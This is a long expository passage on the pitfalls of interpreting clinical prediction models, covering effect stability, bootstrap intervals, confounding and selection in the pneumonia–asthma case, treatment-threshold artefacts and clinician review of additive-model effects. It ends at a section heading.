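Two models trained on the same patients can predict equally well but have different predictor effects. *Prediction of future aging-related slow gait and its determinants with deep learning* (Deatsch, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical example. It used 3,821 walking-speed measurements from 1,363 volunteers in the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging, who tend to be healthier and better educated than the general population. A neural network and a logistic regression each used 15 predictors, including age, grip strength, body-mass index and self-rated sleep quality, to predict whether someone walked slowly or would do so within 6 or 10 years.

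Both models did best at predicting who would fall below 0.8 metres per second within 10 years. The network had a sensitivity of 81.2% and a specificity of 87.9%, compared with 84.5% and 86.3% for the regression. The team calculated Sobol indices and called a predictor significant if its index exceeded 0.05. Five predictors were significant in the network and nine in the regression. Four were significant in both: age, grip strength, BMI and hypertension. Sleep quality was significant only in the network.

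Deatsch and colleagues suggest that sleep quality may have a nonlinear effect that the regression could not represent. That is possible, but another of their experiments weakens the case for it. A network retrained on only age, sex, BMI, grip strength and a cognitive score, with no information about sleep, predicted slow walking almost as well as one using all 15 predictors. Its Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.68, compared with 0.69. Age mattered far more, since the index fell to 0.49 without it and was 0.65 with only age and sex.

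The count of five against nine also depends on the cut-off. Indices of 0.049 and 0.051 are practically equal, but only one counts as significant. The cut-off is not a test of statistical significance, because it doesn't account for sampling error.

The indices also depend on how the team drew its artificial patients. They used the Python library SALib, but the main text does not give the distributions they chose. By default, SALib draws each input independently and evenly across a range. If they kept that default, a yes-or-no condition could take values such as 0.4, and a condition that 3% of people have would have nearly three times its real variance. Independent draws would also ignore the correlation of 0.54 between age and grip strength, the strongest among the 15 predictors. Using the same draws for both models would keep the comparison fair, but the indices might not describe the actual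 participants.

Models with and without interactions were also about equally accurate in the heart-transplant study, so accuracy is not a reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

Chang and colleagues reported in 2021 that, even among additive models, different algorithms for fitting the same data can produce equally accurate models whose curves contradict each other.

### Do interaction rankings carry over?

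In *ORACLE*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether two neural networks trained on the same data have the same strongest interactions. Their method divides each predictor into bins and finds the one-way and two-way tables that best reproduce a network's predictions. They ranked pairs of predictors using one network, then scored the ranking against the two-way effects of another network of a different size. A score of 1 means the ranking put the second network's five strongest pairs in the same order as that network did.

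ORACLE's average scores were 0.998 on artificial data, 0.956 on measurements of noise from aircraft wings and 0.993 on data about a robot arm. On the wing data, five methods based on Shapley values scored between 0.70 and 0.79. The paper describes ORACLE's results there as consistently above the others, but the 95% intervals overlap heavily (0.76 to 1.00 for ORACLE and 0.59 to 1.00 for the best of the five). The test was also easy, because five predictors make only ten pairs and half of them are in the top five. It used functional ANOVA to define the right answer, which put methods that measure interactions differently at a disadvantage.

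The number of bins also affected the result. On the wing data, the score was 0.91 with three bins per predictor, 0.97 with five, 0.89 with seven and 0.84 with nine. With few bins, a table can miss the shape of an interaction, and with many, some cells contain hardly any records. When the inputs were abstract features that other networks had extracted from images and text, the Shapley-based methods gave more consistent rankings. Clinical predictors are more like the wing data because each has its own meaning, but a hospital model usually has far more predictors than the five in that dataset.

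### What another sample of patients would change

Effects also depend on which patients happened to be in the data. The two ways to measure this can give very different intervals.

An analyst can check how much the effects vary between samples by keeping the trained model fixed, drawing many new samples from the existing patients and recalculating the effects in each. This is quick, but it shows only how precisely the analyst has averaged the model's predictions. To see how much the model itself might have differed, the analyst has to refit it, which means training it again from scratch on a new sample and then calculating its effects.

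Suppose the risks of 1,000 patients follow the A-and-B score, and a team estimates the log-odds in each of the four groups from the observed deaths. For a fixed model, adding A raises the log-odds by 1 for half the patients and by 3 for the other half, so the average change is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. The standard error of the average is 1/√1000, or about 0.03, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 2.1.

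Refitting the model adds the uncertainty in the estimated risks to the interval. With 250 patients per group, the standard error of the average change is about 0.22, and the interval widens to roughly 1.6 to 2.4. For the interaction, whose true size is also 2, the interval would be about 1.2 to 2.8. If a study only re-explained its model without refitting it, the interval for the one-way effect would be about a seventh as wide as it should be.

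Analysts usually refit with the bootstrap. They draw a sample of patients with replacement, the same size as the original data, so some patients appear several times and about 37% are left out. They then repeat the whole procedure on this sample, including any tuning and selection of terms, and record each curve's height at the same fixed predictor values. After a few hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the heights at each value forms the interval.

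If people contribute several measurements each, as in the slow-gait study, the analyst should resample people rather than measurements, because repeated measurements of one person carry less information than measurements of different people. Copies of the same patient should also stay together when the procedure splits the data for tuning. Otherwise the model is partly tuned on patients already used to fit it, which favours models that are too flexible.

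When the procedure selects which terms to include, an interval around a term's curve is incomplete without the proportion of refits that selected the term. If a two-way effect appears in 40% of refits, an interval based on only those refits doesn't show that the effect was absent from the other 60%.

### What an interval leaves out

A bootstrap interval describes what the same procedure might have produced with other patients from the same population. It doesn't account for errors that every refit repeats. If the model smooths away a sharp threshold in creatinine clearance, it will do so in nearly every sample, and the interval can be narrow even though the curve has the wrong shape. The interval also doesn't show how the explanation would change at a different hospital, with another type of model, or with conditional instead of marginal averaging.

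Most such intervals are also pointwise, meaning they aim to cover the true curve 95% of the time at each single value. The chance that the band contains the entire curve is lower. A small bump that seems just large enough to be real therefore warrants caution, especially if nobody predicted it.

An interval for an importance share that excludes zero is no evidence that the predictor matters. The share is based on a variance, which cannot be negative, and noise makes even a useless predictor's curve vary slightly. Such a predictor's share will be above zero in practically every refit unless the procedure drops it. To judge whether a predictor matters, an analyst can shuffle its values among patients, retrain the model and see how large a share it gets by chance.

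Bayesian models produce intervals without repeated resampling. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes drawing many versions of an additive network, each with probability proportional to how well it agrees with the data and with assumptions made beforehand. The spread of their curves gives a 95% credible interval. This interval depends on the assumptions as well as the data, and it cannot show what a different kind of model would have found.

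### How stable are fitted effects?

Park and colleagues also measured stability directly by training each model on five random parts of the same dataset. For each effect and each record, they compared the five estimates $f^1, \dots, f^5$ with their mean $\bar f$:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{\sum_{j}(f^j - \bar f)^2}{\sum_{j}(f^j)^2}$$

This disagreement measure, averaged over records and effects, is 0 if all five models agree and 1 if their estimates cancel out completely. Five independent draws of pure noise would average 0.8.

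One of their eight datasets is medical, with 30 measurements of a breast tumour from each of 569 patients. For one-way effects, the instability was 0.10 for their Bayesian network, 0.29 for an older network that also forces effects to average to zero, and 0.57 for a neural additive model. With two-way effects included, the figures rose to 0.63, 0.68 and 0.73.

The effects were unstable even though the models distinguished the two kinds of tumour almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.976 and 0.998. The average may make the effects look less stable than they are, because it gives all 465 equal weight. Most of the 435 pairs probably have no real interaction, so their estimated effects are bound to be noisy. An average weighted by importance would be more useful to clinicians, who will look only at the strongest effects.

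The Bayesian network had the most stable one-way effects on all eight datasets. With two-way effects included, it was the most stable on five of the seven datasets where all three models could be trained, and the older network was more stable on the other two.

Stable estimates can still be wrong, so the team also used artificial data in which they knew the true effects. Only 10 of the 50 predictors affected the outcome. They used AUROC to measure how well each model's effect sizes separated real two-way effects from absent ones. Across three test functions, the Bayesian network scored between 0.92 and 1.00. The neural additive model scored 0.51, 0.84 and 0.54, so its ranking of pairs was hardly better than chance on two of the functions. A likely reason is that this model does not prevent effects from moving between the one-way and two-way terms, the problem that purification corrects.

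### Plots that hide what a model does

Someone who wants to hide a model's behaviour can exploit marginal averaging. Xin and colleagues reported in 2024 that one can alter a model so that its partial-dependence plots look harmless while its predictions for real people stay nearly the same.

An invented case shows how this works. Suppose a risk model uses type of insurance and type of hospital. Half the patients go to hospitals that accept everyone, a quarter to hospitals that accept only private insurance and a quarter to hospitals that accept only public insurance. In the mixed hospitals, the model adds 1 to the log-odds of publicly insured patients. To find the effect of insurance, marginal averaging switches every patient from private to public insurance and compares the predictions:

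| Hospital | Share of patients | Combination that never occurs | Change in log-odds from private to public insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everyone | 50% | None | +1 |
| Private insurance only | 25% | Public insurance | −1 |
| Public insurance only | 25% | Private insurance | −1 |

The average change is 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the plot for insurance is flat. The developer can choose both values of −1 freely, because each depends on a prediction for a combination that never occurs. This choice doesn't change any real patient's predicted risk, so no test of accuracy on real patients could detect it.

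The same thing could happen by accident. Individual curves would reveal it here, because half of them rise and half fall. Comparing predicted risks for publicly and privately insured patients in the mixed hospitals would also reveal it. SHAP values with marginal averaging use the same invented records, so they don't automatically protect against it. Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that deliberate changes can produce almost any attribution map while barely affecting the prediction.

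### What a reader can ask for

A reader of a clinical paper can't rerun the model, but can ask the authors for these results:

- The kind of averaging, the scale (risk or log-odds) and the reference patients behind every curve, share or SHAP value.
- Two-way effects beside any SHAP values.
- The main curves from at least one other type of model with similar accuracy.
- The model's performance after removing a supposedly important predictor and retraining.
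- Intervals from refitting the whole procedure, with the proportion of refits that selected each term.
- Individual curves for the most important predictors, and a count of the altered records that resemble no real patient.
- Fidelity on patients whose data the authors did not use to fit the explanation.

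## Do the effects show what drives patients' outcomes?

A one-way curve can be wrong about what would help a patient even when it describes the model exactly and the model predicts deaths well. In medicine, the usual reason is that doctors give more care to the patients they worry about, so hospital records show each patient's risk after that care.

### Asthma in the pneumonia data

The asthma example that Padmanabhan and colleagues retell comes from a US project in the mid-1990s. The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate model made of readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.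 The team assumed that the networks had learned this too. Nobody could tell what else the networks had learned, so the team chose logistic regression for use on real patients.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues described this history and found the same pattern in an additive model, a forerunner of the EBM. They trained the model on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. By their account, the pattern arose because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, where they received aggressive treatment.

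Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | Risk with ordinary care | Risk with intensive care | Share who get intensive care | Recorded death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No asthma** | 10% | 3% | 10% | 9.3% |
| **Asthma** | 20% | 6% | 90% | 7.4% |

Asthma doubles the risk of death under either kind of care, but patients with asthma still die less often than patients without it. A model that predicts a 7.4% risk for patients with asthma is well calibrated as long as doctors keep treating them the same way. If a hospital relies on that prediction to withhold intensive care from them, their risk rises to 20%.

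Adding intensive care to the model as a predictor would solve the problem in this example, because the hospital could then estimate each patient's risk under ordinary care. This approach often fails with real records, because doctors also choose intensive care when a patient looks ill in ways that nobody writes down. Patients with the same recorded values but different care therefore differ in how ill they are.

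The explanation for the asthma pattern began as an informed guess. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors said hospitals probably admitted patients with asthma immediately. They also thought people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble and seek care sooner, which would lower their risk even if hospitals treated everyone the same.

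### Jumps and reversals in risk curves

If treatment can reverse the effect of asthma, it should also change the curves for blood tests and vital signs. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for such changes with additive models made of one-way curves. They began with a 1989 database of pneumonia patients from 78 US hospitals. After adjustment for the other recorded predictors, the odds of death were 20% lower with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. For a patient with a risk of 10.9%, the average in Caruana and colleagues' data, 20% lower odds means a risk of about 8.9%.

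Both papers take their pneumonia records from the same 1997 study, so this finding does not independently confirm the 2015 result. Caruana and colleagues had already noticed the patterns for lung disease and chest pain, and suspected that those patients also received earlier and more aggressive care.

Some measurement curves also had surprising shapes. Risk fell when creatinine exceeded 5 mg/dL, a level that indicates advanced kidney failure. Risk rose sharply when systolic blood pressure dropped below 80. For blood urea nitrogen, another marker of kidney function, risk climbed steeply between 30 and 40 mg/dL and then stayed flat up to 80.

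A treatment threshold can produce both jumps and reversals. If doctors treat a share $q(x)$ of the patients whose measurement is $x$, and treated and untreated patients are otherwise alike, then

$$\text{recorded risk}(x) = q(x)\,r_{\text{treated}}(x) + (1 - q(x))\,r_{\text{untreated}}(x)$$

Suppose the untreated risk is 5% per mg/dL of creatinine and the treated risk is always 15%. The two risks are equal at 3 mg/dL, so that is the best point to start treatment. The table shows what happens if doctors instead treat everyone from 4 mg/dL upwards, or if the share they treat rises steadily from none at 3 mg/dL to everyone at 5 mg/dL.

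| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Untreated risk | Recorded risk, strict threshold at 4 | Recorded risk, gradual change from 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 3.5 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 16.9% |
| Just under 4 | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% | 17.5% |
| 4.5 | 22.5% | 15% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 25% | 15% | 15% |

The strict threshold produces a sudden drop at 4, and the gradual change produces a smooth hump. Either way, earlier treatment would have saved some of the patients with values between 3 and 4 who die.

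Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases of this kind, varying how a treatment might help (in four ways) and whether adherence to a threshold was strict or loose. Strict adherence could produce jumps, and loose adherence turned them into reversals. The simulations show that treatment can create these shapes, but other mechanisms can too, so they don't establish that treatment created the shapes in the hospital data.

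To find the shapes automatically, the team used two tests. The first takes a step in a curve, replaces it with a straight line between the neighbouring points, and compares how well the two versions fit the observed deaths:

$$T = \ell(\text{curve with the step}) - \ell(\text{curve with the line})$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, so a large positive $T$ favours a real jump. If the comparison uses the same patients as the original fit, the stepped version has an advantage, because the step was fitted to those patients' deaths. The second test looks for peaks, where the slope changes from positive to negative. It excludes dips, because a dip in the middle of a curve usually marks the healthy range. Refitting on 100 bootstrap samples gives intervals for both.

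The team then compared three releases of MIMIC, a database from one hospital, using 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays that included intensive care. Some oddities faded over the years. The risk associated with blood urea nitrogen rose sharply between 20 and 35 mg/dL in the oldest release, but the rise was smaller later. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, but one at 80 remained.

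Other oddities persisted or grew. In all three releases, risk began to fall once serum sodium passed 150 mEq/L, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. In the newest release, risk was highest at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell steeply above 5. The older severity scores APACHE II and SOFA both have a cut-off at 3.5, within that highest-risk range.

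### What the treatment records leave open

The newest MIMIC release also records treatments, and their patterns roughly match the risk curves. Patients received more water and electrolyte replacement at the sodium levels where risk began to fall. Use of continuous dialysis, a slow form given to intensive-care patients, rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL. The rise at 6 fits the treatment explanation better than the rise at 3, because risk was highest between 3 and 5, where dialysis use had already increased.

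These records show who received a treatment but not whether it helped. Doctors would give more dialysis to patients with higher creatinine even if dialysis had no effect on survival. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that definite causal conclusions will require prospective studies.

The creatinine curve also has a rival explanation, because high creatinine can go with better survival even when every patient gets dialysis. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients*, studied 1,600 intensive-care patients who all received dialysis for acute kidney injury. Within 30 days, 44.9% of those with creatinine below 4 mg/dL died, compared with 21.9% of those at or above 4. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of death were still 77% higher in the low-creatinine group. The pattern also appeared in 694 patients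 from MIMIC-III, one of the databases Lengerich and colleagues used.

Muscle may be part of the reason, because creatinine comes mainly from muscle and a frail patient can have a fairly low level despite failing kidneys. In 2,200 patients on continuous dialysis, *The effects of muscle mass and quality on mortality* found that those with more muscle were less likely to die. Excess fluid also dilutes creatinine, and 30.1% of Chang and colleagues' low-creatinine group had fluid overload, compared with 13.7% of the other group.

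This doesn't rule out the treatment explanation either. Someone whose creatinine is only 2 usually needs another serious reason to start dialysis, so a study limited to dialysis patients will include especially sick people with low creatinine. In *Fluid balance-adjusted creatinine at initiation of continuous venovenous hemofiltration and mortality*, low creatinine predicted death only after the researchers corrected it for fluid balance, so the result is sensitive to the measure used.

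A jump at a round number is better evidence of human decisions than a reversal is, because the body doesn't change abruptly when someone turns 80. The decisions could be about treatment, but they could also be about whom the hospital admits, how staff record a value, or when families choose to stop life support.

### Proxies

Under the muscle explanation, creatinine predicts death partly because it is a proxy for muscle mass, which the model doesn't include. A good proxy improves a model's predictions, but changing it may do nothing for the patient. For example, giving someone creatinine would not make them stronger.

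Treatments are often proxies for the illness they treat. Caruana and colleagues also modelled readmission within 30 days, using 3,956 predictors. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, including chemotherapy, steroids and an anti-nausea medicine. Together they added about 1.5 to the log-odds, multiplying the odds of readmission by more than four. The patient probably had a cancer that was responding poorly to treatment, so withholding the drugs would probably not have made readmission less likely.

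Even a missing test can be a proxy for a patient's health. In the pneumonia data, patients without a blood urea nitrogen result had a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. Age can also stand in for social circumstances. The curve for age and pneumonia risk had a small jump at 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity, insurance or willingness to seek care early.

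### Selection into the dataset

Intensive care may not fully explain the asthma pattern. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* followed people with severe sepsis who were all in intensive care, so admission cannot explain a difference in deaths among them. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. However, the groups may have differed in other ways, and sepsis is a different condition.

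Selection could make asthma appear to lower the risk of death from pneumonia. The pneumonia database contains only hospital inpatients, and asthma may affect who is admitted. Suppose 20% of people with pneumonia have a severe case, whether or not they have asthma. Without asthma, the risk of death is 20% in severe cases and 2% in mild ones, and asthma doubles both. If doctors admit all severe cases and everyone with asthma, the risk of death among inpatients is 11.2% with asthma and 20% without it.

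The inpatients without asthma are then all severe cases, and 20% of them die, compared with 11.2% of the inpatients with asthma, most of whom have mild cases. Asthma looks protective even though it doubles everyone's risk and nobody gets better treatment. A model that included an accurate measure of severity would avoid this error, so the size of the error in the real data depends on how well the recorded predictors capture severity.

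*Asthma and treatment with inhaled corticosteroids* (Ekbom, Quint and colleagues, 2019) found asthma in 21.8% of people in a general population sample who had been hospitalised with pneumonia and in 7.8% of those who had not. Asthma may make pneumonia more likely, doctors may admit people with asthma more readily, or both.

A similar pattern appeared during the pandemic. In *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, asthma was associated with 22% lower odds of death overall and 27% lower odds among hospitalised patients. Selection into hospital could explain why the odds were lower among hospitalised patients, but the two estimates are too close to show that it had an effect.

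### Mediators and the Table 2 fallacy

A model can also understate a real cause because it includes the cause's consequences. Suppose diabetes can damage the kidneys and the model is

$$\text{log-odds} = -3 + 0.2 \times \text{diabetes} + 1.0 \times \text{kidney failure}$$

Half of the people with diabetes have kidney failure, compared with a tenth of the others, and diabetes causes the whole difference. Kidney failure is then a mediator, a step on the path from the cause to the outcome. Marginal averaging changes diabetes but leaves kidney failure unchanged, so the one-way effect rises by only 0.2. Preventing diabetes would also prevent some kidney failure, which adds 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4 to the effect on average. The total effect of diabetes is therefore 0.6, three times the one-way effect.

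The importance shares are an even worse guide to prevention. If 20% of patients have diabetes, its one-way effect accounts for less than 4% of the variance and that of kidney failure accounts for 82%, although diabetes causes 44% of the kidney failure. Conditional averaging would give the full 0.6 here, but only because nothing else in the example affects both diabetes and death.

The direct and total effects can have opposite signs. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2021) gives an example from Boston house prices. Houses farther from the main employment centres cost more overall, perhaps because crime is lower there. But a random forest predicted lower prices farther out when crime and the other predictors were held fixed.

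Epidemiologists are familiar with a version of this problem in ordinary regression. The second table of a medical paper often lists an adjusted odds ratio for every variable in the model, and readers tend to interpret them all the same way. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) explain why this is wrong, using a model that predicts stroke from HIV infection, smoking and age. They assume that age affects smoking, that both affect the chance of HIV infection, and that all three affect the risk of stroke.

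The coefficient for HIV then gives its total effect, because the model adjusts for age and smoking, the two things that influence both HIV and stroke. The coefficient for smoking leaves out any effect smoking has through HIV. The coefficient for age leaves out the effects age has through smoking and HIV.

Now suppose an unrecorded factor influences both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still correct, but the smoking coefficient is now confounded, meaning it mixes smoking's effect with that of the unrecorded factor. The age coefficient is also wrong, even though the unrecorded factor is unrelated to age. If older people and people with the unrecorded factor both smoke more, then among people who smoke equally, the younger ones are more likely to have the factor. Adjusting for smoking therefore creates a link between age and the unrecorded factor.

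Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the main exposure's effect, or fitting a different model for each factor. In the simpler version of their example, estimating the total effect of HIV requires a model with HIV, smoking and age, estimating that of smoking requires a model with only smoking and age, and estimating that of age requires a model with age alone. Five years later, *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy* (Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues, 2018) still described tables that mix direct and total effects as common.

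Readers can easily mistake the one-way curves from a single clinical model for evidence of what drives patients' outcomes. More flexible curves don't help, because the problem is which predictors the model contains. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing predictors and retraining would change some of the remaining curves.

### When a curve has a causal reading

A one-way curve can sometimes show the effect of changing a factor. Zhao and Hastie point out that the formula for a partial-dependence plot is the same as the back-door adjustment, a formula that Judea Pearl derived in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data:

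$$E[Y \mid do(X_i = x)] = E\big[F(x, X_{-i})\big]$$

The left side is the average outcome if someone set predictor $i$ to $x$ for every patient, and the right side is the marginal average of the predicted risk. The two are equal only under certain conditions:

- The model's prediction must be close to the true risk for every combination of values that enters the average.
- None of the other predictors may be a consequence of predictor $i$.
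- The other predictors must block every "back-door path", a route by which something else influences both predictor $i$ and the outcome.

Researchers cannot confirm the last two conditions from the data alone. They also need a causal diagram, based on medical knowledge, that shows what influences what. Predictive accuracy cannot replace this diagram, because the consequences of a disease are often the best predictors of death.

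Pigot and colleagues' heart-transplant neural network used both creatinine clearance and dialysis as inputs. Poor kidney function is a reason to start dialysis, so the curve for clearance does not meet the second condition and leaves out any effect of clearance that works through dialysis.

The time the donor heart spends without a blood supply is a better candidate for a causal reading. It is determined late, so it can't affect the recipient's earlier kidney function or diagnosis. Its curve could still mislead if surgeons accept distant hearts mainly for patients who urgently need a transplant, or if a difficult operation both prolongs the delay and raises the risk. The curve would then show the effect of the delay only if the other predictors captured those influences.

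The formula above is for average risk, but most clinical curves in this field average log-odds. Under the same conditions, a log-odds curve shows the average change in patients' log-odds, which doesn't convert directly into a change in the number of deaths.

The choice of model can also change the estimated effect. Zhao and Hastie fitted three kinds of tree ensemble to data on car fuel economy and found that the small effect of acceleration did not have the same direction in all three. They advise using plots of such effects to suggest causal hypotheses, but not as a replacement for a randomised trial or a carefully designed observational study.

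Importance measures have a causal reading under similar conditions, but it is a limited one. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, define a factor's importance as the increase in prediction error when a patient's value is swapped for another patient's. They show that this equals an average of squared treatment effects if there is no unmeasured confounding and every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. For a treatment assigned at random to a proportion $p$ of patients, the importance is

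$$2p(1-p)\,E[\text{effect}^2]$$

Suppose a treatment lowers the risk by 10 percentage points in half the patients and raises it by 10 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, but its importance is above zero, which correctly shows that the treatment matters. Because importance is computed from squared effects, it doesn't show which patients the treatment helps and which it harms. Importance also falls by about four-fifths if 5% of patients get the treatment instead of 50%, even though the treatment's effects are unchanged.

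### Who benefits from a treatment?

A two-way effect between a treatment and a patient's age can arise even when the treatment does nothing, though it may look like evidence that the treatment works better at some ages. Suppose half the patients in each age group are frail and have a 30% risk of death, and the other half are robust and have a 10% risk. Doctors give the treatment to frail younger patients, who seem to need it most, and to robust older patients, who seem able to tolerate it, but nobody records frailty.

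Among younger patients, 30% of those treated die, compared with 10% of those untreated. Among older patients, the figures are reversed. A model trained on these records has a large two-way effect between treatment and age, and a reader would conclude that the treatment harms younger patients and helps older ones.

Randomly assigning the treatment within each age group would remove this error. The difference in benefit between the age groups would then be real, apart from chance, and doctors could use it to decide whom to treat. But age itself might not cause the difference. Westreich and Greenland make this point about smoking and HIV. An unrecorded factor that is more common in smokers could make HIV more dangerous for them, in which case quitting smoking wouldn't make HIV less dangerous.

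The pneumonia model has a two-way effect that probably arose in a similar way. Among patients with cancer, risk decreased with age. Caruana and colleagues think this reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers. If so, the type of cancer explains the pattern, and youth does not make a given cancer deadlier.

Because interactions depend on the scale, a treatment with no two-way effect on the log-odds scale can still lower risk by very different amounts in different patients. A treatment that halves everyone's odds of death lowers a 5% risk by about 2.4 percentage points and a 40% risk by 15. Deciding who should get a scarce treatment requires an estimate of how much it lowers risk for each kind of patient, from a trial or a comparison that accounts for confounding.

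### Finding bad data and poor thresholds

Effect curves can expose errors in the records even when they reveal little about causes. In the pneumonia data, the curve for heart rate was high at both ends and uninformative between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. The value was 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because the people who compiled the data had entered every normal rate, from 40 to 120, as 0. An AUROC would not have revealed this, and a hospital that entered actual heart rates in that range would have been using the model where it had no data.

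The curves can also show where to question a treatment rule. If doctors follow a threshold strictly, patients just below and just above it should be nearly alike except for their treatment. A sudden drop in risk at the threshold then suggests that treatment would also help some patients below it. A formal version of this comparison, called a regression-discontinuity design, requires checking that nothing else changes at the threshold, including how staff record the measurement.

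A smooth peak is harder to act on. If dialysis explains why risk falls at very high creatinine, starting it earlier might save some patients with levels between 3 and 5 mg/dL. If muscle mass explains the fall, earlier dialysis would expose those patients to its complications for no benefit. The curve looks the same under either explanation, so telling them apart requires a trial that assigns similar patients to start dialysis at different points.

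## What happens when clinicians inspect and correct the effects?

A suspicious curve is easy to change in an additive model, because deleting or redrawing one effect leaves the others unchanged. A team can also retrain the model with a constraint that forbids certain curve shapes, and this works for some black-box models too. All of these methods alter patients' predicted risks, and clinicians usually have to decide whether to use them without knowing why the curve has its shape.

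### Removing effects from a readmission model

In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) had clinicians delete effects from an EBM. The model predicts whether a patient who leaves intensive care will be readmitted or die within three days. One of these outcomes followed 5.7% of the 15,589 stays in the data, which came from University Hospital Münster between 2006 and 2019.

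The team turned 169 variables into 1,423 predictors, because a repeated measurement can enter a model as a minimum, maximum, median, spread or trend over several periods. Nobody could inspect that many curves, so they allowed at most 80 one-way and 20 two-way effects and added them in order of importance. They ended up with 80 one-way and 5 two-way effects.

Two senior physicians and the model's developer then reviewed all 85 effects in four hours, or about three minutes each. One physician worked in the intensive care units and the other was responsible for their data systems. They had agreed beforehand on four possible problems. An effect might reproduce a disparity in care, reflect an artefact in the data, contradict medical knowledge, or have no clear meaning. They found problems with 33 effects and removed 18, including all five two-way effects. Of the 18, ten had no clear meaning, six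 reflected artefacts and six contradicted medical knowledge; some had more than one problem.

The best-justified removals were five curves for partial thromboplastin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot. The reviewers saw in histograms that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure starting in 2019. The model gave a lower risk to patients whose highest value was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds, but this came from the old procedure for heart-surgery patients and would not apply to new patients.

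The reviewers could read the heat maps of the two-way effects but couldn't work out the clinical implications, because doctors rarely think about such combinations of variables. One heat map, for example, paired age with how much a patient's acid–base balance had varied over three days.

The table shows performance on the test data at each step. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, averaged over possible thresholds. A useless model's score is about equal to the proportion of all patients who have the outcome.

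| Version of the model | One-way effects | Two-way effects | PR-AUC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All predictors | 1,423 | 0 | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| Most important one-way effects | 80 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Two-way effects added | 80 | 5 | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| After inspection | 67 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.680 |

Dropping the two-way effects explains the gain over the 85-effect model that Hegselmann and colleagues attribute to inspection. The 80 one-way curves alone already had an AUROC of 0.681. Removing 13 of those curves left the AUROC practically unchanged and lowered the PR-AUC from 0.130 to 0.119. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.02 or 0.03, so that drop could be chance.

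The two-way effects had the five highest importance scores of all 85 effects, yet the model predicted better without them, probably because they had fitted noise.

The inspected model did about as well as a gradient-boosted model with all 1,423 predictors, which had an AUROC of 0.665. Neither was very accurate. To catch half of the readmissions, the inspected model would raise about eight false alarms for every correct one. An EBM had an AUROC of 0.760 on the MIMIC-IV database, but the team had retrained it on that data. The result therefore supports using an EBM but doesn't show whether the curves approved in Münster would hold at another hospital.

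### Can doctors read the curves?

Members of the same group had already tested how well doctors understand such plots. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) recruited 12 doctors from one department in Münster. After a ten-minute video, each doctor examined four curves and four heat maps from a model that predicts death in hospital. The researchers had chosen half of the plots because these plots contradicted medical knowledge.

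When reading off the risk for a given value, or the value for a given risk, the doctors got 9% of 192 readings wrong. They also misjudged 17% of 360 true-or-false statements about the plots, such as that risk increases above 15 breaths per minute. Guessing would get half of these right, so doctors who understood two-thirds of the statements and guessed the rest would also get about 17% wrong. Their median rating of their own understanding was nevertheless "certain". Residents made more errors than specialists (22% against 11%), but heat maps were not much harder to read than curves.

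The doctors hardly agreed on which effects to keep. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01, where 1 means that raters always agree and 0 means that they agree only as often as expected by chance. Some doctors kept most of the effects and said they would treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only those that matched what they knew. Three other reviewers might therefore have removed quite different effects from the readmission model.

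The reviewers of that model also noticed that they tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that they relied more on the model when a curve was hard to understand. Both habits make reviewers more likely to leave a faulty curve in the model.

Twelve doctors from one department are a small sample, and the researchers had to design their own questionnaire. They had expected low agreement, because whether to keep an effect is very open to interpretation. After the readmission study, Hegselmann and colleagues suggested that reviewers could set more specific rules if the model had a clear use. For example, a curve that is acceptable for comparing hospitals' death rates may be dangerous for deciding whom to discharge.

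### Redrawing a curve

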